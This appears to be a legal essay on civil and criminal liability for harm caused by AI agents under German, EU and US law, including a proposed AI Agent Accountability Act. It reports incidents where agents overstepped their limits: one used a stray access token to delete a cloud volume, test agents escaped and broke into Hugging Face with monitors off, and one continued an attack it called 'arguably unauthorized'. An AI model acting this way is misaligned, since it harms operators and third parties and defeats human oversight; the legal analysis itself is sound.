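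This change could help the private customer, who could sue the developer and ask the court to order the hosting company to hand over the agent's logs. But A&O Shearman point out that third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and that their refusal does not lead the court to presume a defect.

She may still receive little money. She can claim the cost of restoring her files, including new copies of her tax papers. But any photographs that nobody can recover have a market value close to zero, and German law compensates purely emotional loss only in limited cases.

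### Who is left out

Only natural persons can claim under the new Act, so the business customer has no claim against the developer, however badly the agent was designed. A self-employed person can claim, but not for data used for professional purposes, even if the data are also used privately. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms this reading. A freelance designer who uses the same laptop for work and for watching films can claim for damage to the laptop, but not for damage to a folder of drawings that she also shows to clients.

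The directive's stated reason for excluding such data is the risk of too many lawsuits, which is an understandable concern when one faulty agent may delete the files of thousands of firms. However, the exclusion protects developers most when the damage is likely to be largest.

The Act also excludes products that have neither reached the EU market nor been put into service in the EU, such as a model that a laboratory is still testing in California. It is less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased agent that a laboratory in Munich uses for its own everyday work, because "putting into service" includes the first commercial use of a product that was never sold. The laboratory could argue that a test is not yet commercial use, but this argument weakens once the agent does paid work or runs the company's systems.

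The new Act covers none of the break-ins described earlier, because they all happened before 9 December. If an older agent deletes something in 2028, the Product Liability Act of 1989 still applies, and that Act does not cover data loss as such. The exception is an agent that an update or continued learning has substantially changed, because the directive treats it as a new product.

The table applies the rules to the first version of the backup example and to the break-in in Frankfurt. The product liability row assumes that the developer first sold the agent after 9 December.

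| Rule | Private customer | Business customer | Platform in Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Good claim against the hosting company | Good claim, perhaps capped | No contract |
| Section 823(1) | Doubtful, because she does not own the disks | Doubtful for the same reason | Probably succeeds for its own servers if the laboratory was careless |
| Section 823(2) with section 303a or 303b | Fails without intent | Fails without intent | Fails without intent |
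| Section 831 by analogy | Uncertain, with the same dispute over data | Uncertain, with the same dispute over data | Would help to prove carelessness |
| New Product Liability Act | Good claim against the developer for private data | No claim | No claim |

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to cover claims that product liability leaves out. It would have allowed claims by companies as well as private individuals, and against operators as well as developers. It still required fault. But if a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. For high-risk AI systems, courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence.

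In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough and that another law would burden companies. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that without it companies would face differing national rules.

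The withdrawal matters most for victims such as the platform in Frankfurt, which must prove under the ordinary German standard that the laboratory's carelessness caused the break-in. It matters less for the business customer, because the proposal would have made causation easier to prove but left national law to decide whether deleted data count as damaged property.

### Should an operator be liable like a vehicle keeper?

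In Germany the keeper of a car, usually its owner, must pay for injuries and property damage that the car causes in operation, even if nobody drove carelessly. The keeper must have insurance, and the law caps the keeper's liability. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for a similar rule for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and caps of €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. The Commission did not include this rule in its 2022 proposal.

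Supporters argue that an operator, like a keeper, benefits from using something that will sometimes cause damage despite proper care. Insurance can also spread the cost. If 10,000 operators together cause twenty losses of €50,000 in a year, the damage comes to €100 per operator.

This calculation works well for cars because their accidents are mostly independent of one another. With AI agents, a single faulty update could make the same agent delete files at thousands of companies at once, and possibly no insurer could pay for the damage. AI agents also vary much more than cars do. Requiring a dentist to insure an agent that only suggests appointment times would be excessive, so a law would have to define which agents are dangerous enough to require insurance. Operators can also object that the developer often understands the risk better than they do. This does little to justify leaving the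 victim unpaid, though it is a good reason to let operators recover money from the developer afterwards.

Copying the liability rule for cars would not cover lost backups, because that rule applies only to damage to physical things. A useful rule for AI agents would have to cover data, preferably including business data.

German courts are unlikely to create strict liability for operators of AI agents. In 1971 the BGH refused to extend strict liability for gas and electricity lines to a burst water main because it considered that a matter for the legislature. The legislature later added water pipes to the statute, and it still adds such rules one by one. A government bill to make keepers of e-scooters strictly liable went to a vote on 9 July 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*). The product liability directive would not stop Germany from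 making operators of AI agents strictly liable too, since it leaves national liability on other grounds in place.

As of late November, the Commission does not appear to have responded to the break-ins of 2026 by reviving its withdrawn proposal or proposing strict liability for operators. When the Bundestag passed the Product Liability Act in October, it asked the government to examine compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of manufacturers based outside the EU, and a compensation fund financed by industry. A&O Shearman note that this request is not legally binding. It also concerns defective products, so it would not help a company whose servers were attacked by a model still in testing.

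## Should there be a new offence of running AI agents recklessly?

Businesses that have lost only data often have no claim in tort, and the hacking laws require intent or knowledge that careless operators rarely have. A legislature could respond by making it a crime to build or run dangerous AI agents without enough care. On 1 October 2026 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced a bill to do that, the AI Agent Accountability Act. German scholars have discussed a different kind of offence, which would punish people for omitting a required safeguard rather than for the resulting damage.

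### What the Act would punish

According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the Act would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that their agent could hack, but did not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.

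Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley said it would increase criminal penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. If the new offences instead carried the CFAA's current penalties for reckless damage, the maximum would be five years in prison.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the CFAA. California, for example, would gain a federal claim in addition to those under its own consumer-protection law. But this power would probably do little to prevent a first break-in. In American law, attempt and conspiracy generally require intent to commit the crime, so a state could hardly use the power to stop a test that was merely careless.

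The bill's prospects are poor for now. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. On 9 November Dickinson Wright were still writing about what would happen "if it passes". The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and has to start again. (The similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).)

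### Whose recklessness?

In MeriTalk's description of the offence, the operator only has to run the agent knowingly, while the agent "recklessly causes" the damage. But an AI agent has no state of mind in law, so it can't be reckless in the usual sense.

A court could try to make sense of the literal reading. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and the Stanford fellow John Nay, who argue that courts can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without treating the agent as a person. Under their approach, a court would consider how far the agent went beyond what a human had directed and whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, among other factors. A court could judge recklessness similarly, by asking whether a person with the agent's information would have been reckless to act as it did.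 The agent that wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on would plainly count as reckless under this test, and so would a storage agent that deleted a file called "only_copy_do_not_delete".

But the Mondaq article is about civil liability, and the results would be much harsher in criminal law. An operator could buy a well-tested agent, limit its access sensibly and still be guilty because of a line in the agent's log that nobody had read. For the operator, that would effectively be strict liability. After *Morissette* and *Staples*, American courts would probably look for another reading of the statute before imprisoning anyone on that basis.

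The sponsors probably mean the human's recklessness. In the op-ed that set out his plan, Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Congress could make this clear by moving the adverb, so that the offence covered anyone who *recklessly runs* an agent that causes hacking damage. As introduced in 2025, Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill about chatbots and children, was clearer about whose recklessness counts. Its criminal provisions applied to companies that knew of certain risks to minors or recklessly disregarded them. An adverb's position can matter in court, as it did in the Morris case, which depended largely on where Congress had put the word "intentionally".

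Even the phrase "knowingly run" could cause disputes. Dickinson Wright point out that employees sometimes deploy an agent without the company's IT or legal staff knowing about it. The company might then be criminally liable for the employee's conduct, but only if the employee had the required state of mind.

### What a developer has reason to know

Hawley's op-ed and the bill seem to differ on which developers would be guilty. In the op-ed, he proposed charging companies that *know* their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards, and he spoke of agents designed "in a reckless fashion". The bill, as announced two days later, also covers developers who had reason to know. A developer that never realised its agent could hack might be guilty because a careful developer would have realised. Whether the safeguards were reasonable is also an objective question,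 so the offence would be close to negligence.

Courts might read the phrase more narrowly. A federal drug law punishes people who sell certain chemicals knowing, or having "reasonable cause to believe", that the buyer will make illegal drugs from them. In *United States v. Saffo* (2000), the Tenth Circuit looked at what the defendant actually knew and believed rather than what a reasonable person would have thought. The Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, accepted in *United States v. Kaur* (2004) that it was enough for a defendant to know facts that would have made a reasonable person aware of the buyer's plans. If that approach carried over, a developer would at least need to have seen the evidence of its agent's abilities, but it could be guilty even if it had drawn the wrong conclusion from that evidence.

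This hardly matters for the large laboratories, because they measure their models' hacking ability and publish the results. Their defence would have to rest on their safeguards. The clause also requires the developer to know only what the agent can do. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone expected it to break into another company, so the developer clause is much easier to use than the CFAA.

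A small software firm might have a better case on knowledge, but it would first have to find out whether it counts as the developer. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the deletion at PocketOS in more detail. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model. It ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment, found an access token for the cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume. Anthropic could have trained the model not to use credentials it came across, and Cursor could have made its product ask first. If both count as developers, each will say that it relied on the other's safeguards.

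A company can't use a contract to transfer its criminal guilt to a customer, though a contract term may decide who pays a civil claim. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest AI providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

### The backup example and Hugging Face under the Act

In the backup example, the hosting company had lawful access to the storage. If the Act still requires hacking in the usual sense of entering a system without authorisation, it would not change anyone's liability, even that of the manager who read the report on the failed trial. That would be odd, since Hawley defends the law with the principle "if you break it, you pay for it".

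The Act would cover that manager only if it also lowered the mental state required for offence (a)(5)(A), which covers intentional damage even without unauthorised access. A manager who saw the risk of deletions and took it to save money on disks could then be guilty. The staff in the original version still could not be guilty, because none of them saw the risk, unless a court judged the agent's recklessness instead of theirs. The agent's developer faces little risk of liability, because deleting files with access that the operator granted isn't hacking.

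The Hugging Face intrusion is much closer to what the senators have in mind. OpenAI knowingly ran the agents, and if "damage or loss" means either is enough, the clean-up cost would count without proof of damage. If a human must have been reckless, the case still depends on whether the person who let the tests resume knew about the escapes in May. The developer clause avoids that question. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability, so it knew they had some.

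The remaining dispute would be about safeguards. Tech Policy Press (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. A test of hacking ability has to run with the filters off, so this statement is less incriminating than it sounds. But OpenAI's decision to leave its existing monitors off as well would be very hard to defend.

| Case | CFAA today | Operator clause, if the human must be reckless | Operator clause, if the agent's conduct decides | Developer clause |
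|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup example, no warning | No offence | No offence | An offence only if the Act covers lawful access and the agent had signs that the files mattered | No offence |
| Backup example, after the failed trial | No offence | An offence only if the Act covers lawful access | An offence only if the Act covers lawful access | No offence |
| Hugging Face | Intentional access very hard to prove | Depends on what the person who restarted the tests knew | Probably an offence | Probably an offence |

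Anthropic's case shows how broadly the developer clause might apply. Its staff wrongly believed that their models had no internet access. A careful check would probably have revealed the mistake, so a jury could find the safeguards unreasonable and convict, even though nobody had noticed the faulty set-up. Congress may want the offence to cover such errors, but they are very different from reckless design.

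A new offence could not lead to a conviction for the break-ins of 2026, because the US and German constitutions forbid criminal laws that apply to past conduct.

### An offence of leaving out safeguards

Under the offence discussed in Germany, the wrong would occur earlier, when someone intentionally or negligently released or operated a dangerous AI system without the safeguards listed in the statute, such as isolation from the internet, monitoring and a person able to stop it. A court could punish them only if serious harm followed, but the prosecution would not have to prove that they intended or could have foreseen the harm. German lawyers would call the serious harm an objective condition of punishability (*objektive Bedingung der Strafbarkeit*).

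German law already has offences that punish risky behaviour if a particular harm or crime follows. Under section 231 of the Criminal Code, a person who joins a brawl can get up to three years in prison if somebody dies or is seriously injured in it, even if that person's own punches didn't cause the death or injury. Section 323a punishes people who get drunk, intentionally or negligently, and then commit a criminal act they can't be convicted of because they were too drunk to be held responsible. On the usual view, they must be at fault for getting drunk, but not for the later act.

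The offence can satisfy the constitutional requirement of personal guilt because the manager's guilt lies in running the agent recklessly. Suppose a hundred laboratories test hacking agents without the monitors that the law requires, and one agent breaks into a hospital. The managers of all hundred laboratories have done the same avoidable wrong. A court can punish only the manager whose agent happened to cause damage, but the damage doesn't make that manager guiltier than the others. Without the condition that damage must occur, the state could punish all hundred, so the condition favours the accused.

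The argument works only if the conduct deserves punishment even when it causes no harm. Critics of section 323a object that getting drunk at home is legal, so the drinker seems to be punished for the later act, which they may not have been able to foresee. This objection is weaker when someone runs a hacking agent with its monitors off, because that is dangerous in itself, but it would be strong if the statute covered every AI office assistant. The penalty also has to match the seriousness of the missing safeguard rather than the harm, so an offence in this form could not justify a very long sentence, even after a very large disaster.

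Such an offence would also help with the problem of proof in the lorry driver's case, where the cyclist might have died anyway. The prosecution would have to prove that the agent caused the harm, but not that the missing monitors would have prevented it, unless the legislature required a closer link.

The list would determine whether the offence covered the backup example. If the law required a confirmation step before an agent deletes customers' data, the staff who left it out could be guilty even though nobody thought of the archives. If the list covered only hacking agents, the offence would not apply to them.

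Other proposals and existing laws resemble this idea. Abbott and Sarch decided against punishing AI systems. They suggest new negligence offences for people who design, test or operate the systems badly, and possible penalties for designated people who neglect statutory duties. A 2021 report for the Singapore Academy of Law considered duties modelled on workplace safety law. In Britain, workplace safety law already makes it a crime for a business to expose the public to avoidable risks to health or safety. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over dangerous bacteria in its cooling system without requiring proof that anyone could have breathed them in.

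The Model Penal Code also punishes risk without harm. Under section 220.2, recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe with fire, explosives, poison gas or similarly destructive means is a misdemeanour, and causing the catastrophe is a felony. An agent that could shut down a power grid might count as such a means, but the section was written for physical forces, and a court would hesitate to extend it to software.

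### Deterrence and equal treatment

Hawley told the Senate hearing that developers who knew they would be liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their models. That seems likely. A rich company can treat a civil penalty as a cost of doing business, and an insurer may pay part of a damages award, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally.

The size of the deterrent effect is uncertain. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) finds much better evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Break-ins by AI agents can be hard to trace, and the company that ran the agent usually holds most of the evidence. A five-year maximum sentence may therefore deter less than a duty to keep logs. Congress could also increase deterrence without creating a new crime. *Democrat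 rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Hawley also argues that AI companies should bear the same responsibility as other manufacturers. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, quotes him saying that if a faulty product causes harm, "the people who made it have to pay for it". This is a good argument for civil liability, but a weaker one for a new crime. Manufacturers do not usually go to prison for a defect, though they can if they recklessly kill someone, and most of the harm so far has been to data and computers. Equal treatment best supports a crime for agents that can endanger hospitals or power supplies, because people who are careless with chemicals or explosives already risk prosecution.

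RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary, compares the bill to blaming a carmaker because robbers used its car to get away. The comparison would be fair if a criminal had used OpenAI's model to attack Hugging Face, but no such person is known to exist. A better comparison is a carmaker whose driverless prototype leaves the test track and crashes into a shop.

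RedState also warns that heavy liability would slow American companies in their race with China. Any safety rule slows companies somewhat, but a rule that requires a company to switch on monitors it already has would slow it very little. The objection is stronger against a vague rule, because companies would give up useful work to be sure of not breaking it.

### A neutral and clear offence

Leonard Bailey argues that hacking law should not single out a technology, and this objection applies to any statute that defines "AI agent". Such a definition might also cover harmless scripts. An offence of reckless access with any tool would catch careless users of ordinary software.

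The legislature could instead define the offence by the danger, so that it covers anyone who runs a program they know can find and exploit security flaws without further instructions. That would include a worm that escapes from a closed laboratory as well as an AI agent, but not a clean-up script with a typo. It would also exclude the agent in the backup example, which may be right for a law about hacking.

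"Reasonable safeguards" is harder to define. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal statute that left the jury to decide afterwards what had been reasonable, and Justice Holmes remarked that the law is full of such cases. Juries apply a similar standard when a driver kills someone, but drivers have a century of shared experience to go by, which companies running AI agents lack. Chris Painter, who heads METR, told the senators that agents often work too fast and in too great numbers for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Juries might disagree about whether that is reasonable.

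Specific duties would be fairer, because a company can check whether it has met them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Lieu's office, developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records such as model weights. Germany's constitution would probably require a criminal statute to be similarly precise, although the statute could refer to technical rules elsewhere. Section 319 of the Criminal Code, for instance, punishes builders who endanger people's lives or health by breaching generally recognised engineering rules.

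Precise lists of duties go out of date, and a company could follow every item and still run a test that its own engineers thought was reckless. It might work better to make it an offence to breach a listed duty and a separate offence to ignore a danger that the company has actually recognised.

### Tests and disclosure

The most worrying side effect of a new offence would be on safety testing. If staff could go to prison because a model escaped, the easiest way for a company to protect them would be to test less. It might then release a more dangerous model without knowing about the danger or having any record of it.

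A "had reason to know" standard gives a developer less reason to avoid measuring its agent's abilities than a requirement of actual knowledge would. That is an advantage, but the standard also makes it more important that careful testers have a way to stay within the law.

The law could do this by exempting a test if the company had written down the test's purpose and risks beforehand, had somebody outside the team check the isolation, kept monitors running and had a person ready to stop the test. If an agent still got out through a flaw nobody knew about, the staff would commit no offence, provided they stopped the run and told the victim promptly. The exemption should cover only criminal liability, so that the victim could still claim compensation.

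OpenAI's test in July would not have qualified, because the monitors were off. Anthropic's tests would have qualified only if someone had checked the claim that the models had no internet access. The main advantage of these conditions is that both companies could have met them without stopping their tests. A laboratory could still fill in the forms and ignore them, so investigators would need to compare the forms with the logs.

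Disclosure needs separate protection. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about unwanted agent behaviour, but a lawyer whose client faces prison will usually advise against it. Congress could make reports compulsory, as the Kill Switch Act would for some incidents, because American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. Employees do have that privilege, though, and a frightened employee may never tell the company what happened.

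German data protection law offers a useful model. Companies must report certain data breaches, but under section 42 of the Federal Data Protection Act, prosecutors need the consent of whoever made a report to use it in a criminal case against that person. A similar rule for AI incidents would still let prosecutors use evidence they found elsewhere. It would make some convictions harder, but prosecutors would lose little if the incident would otherwise go unreported.
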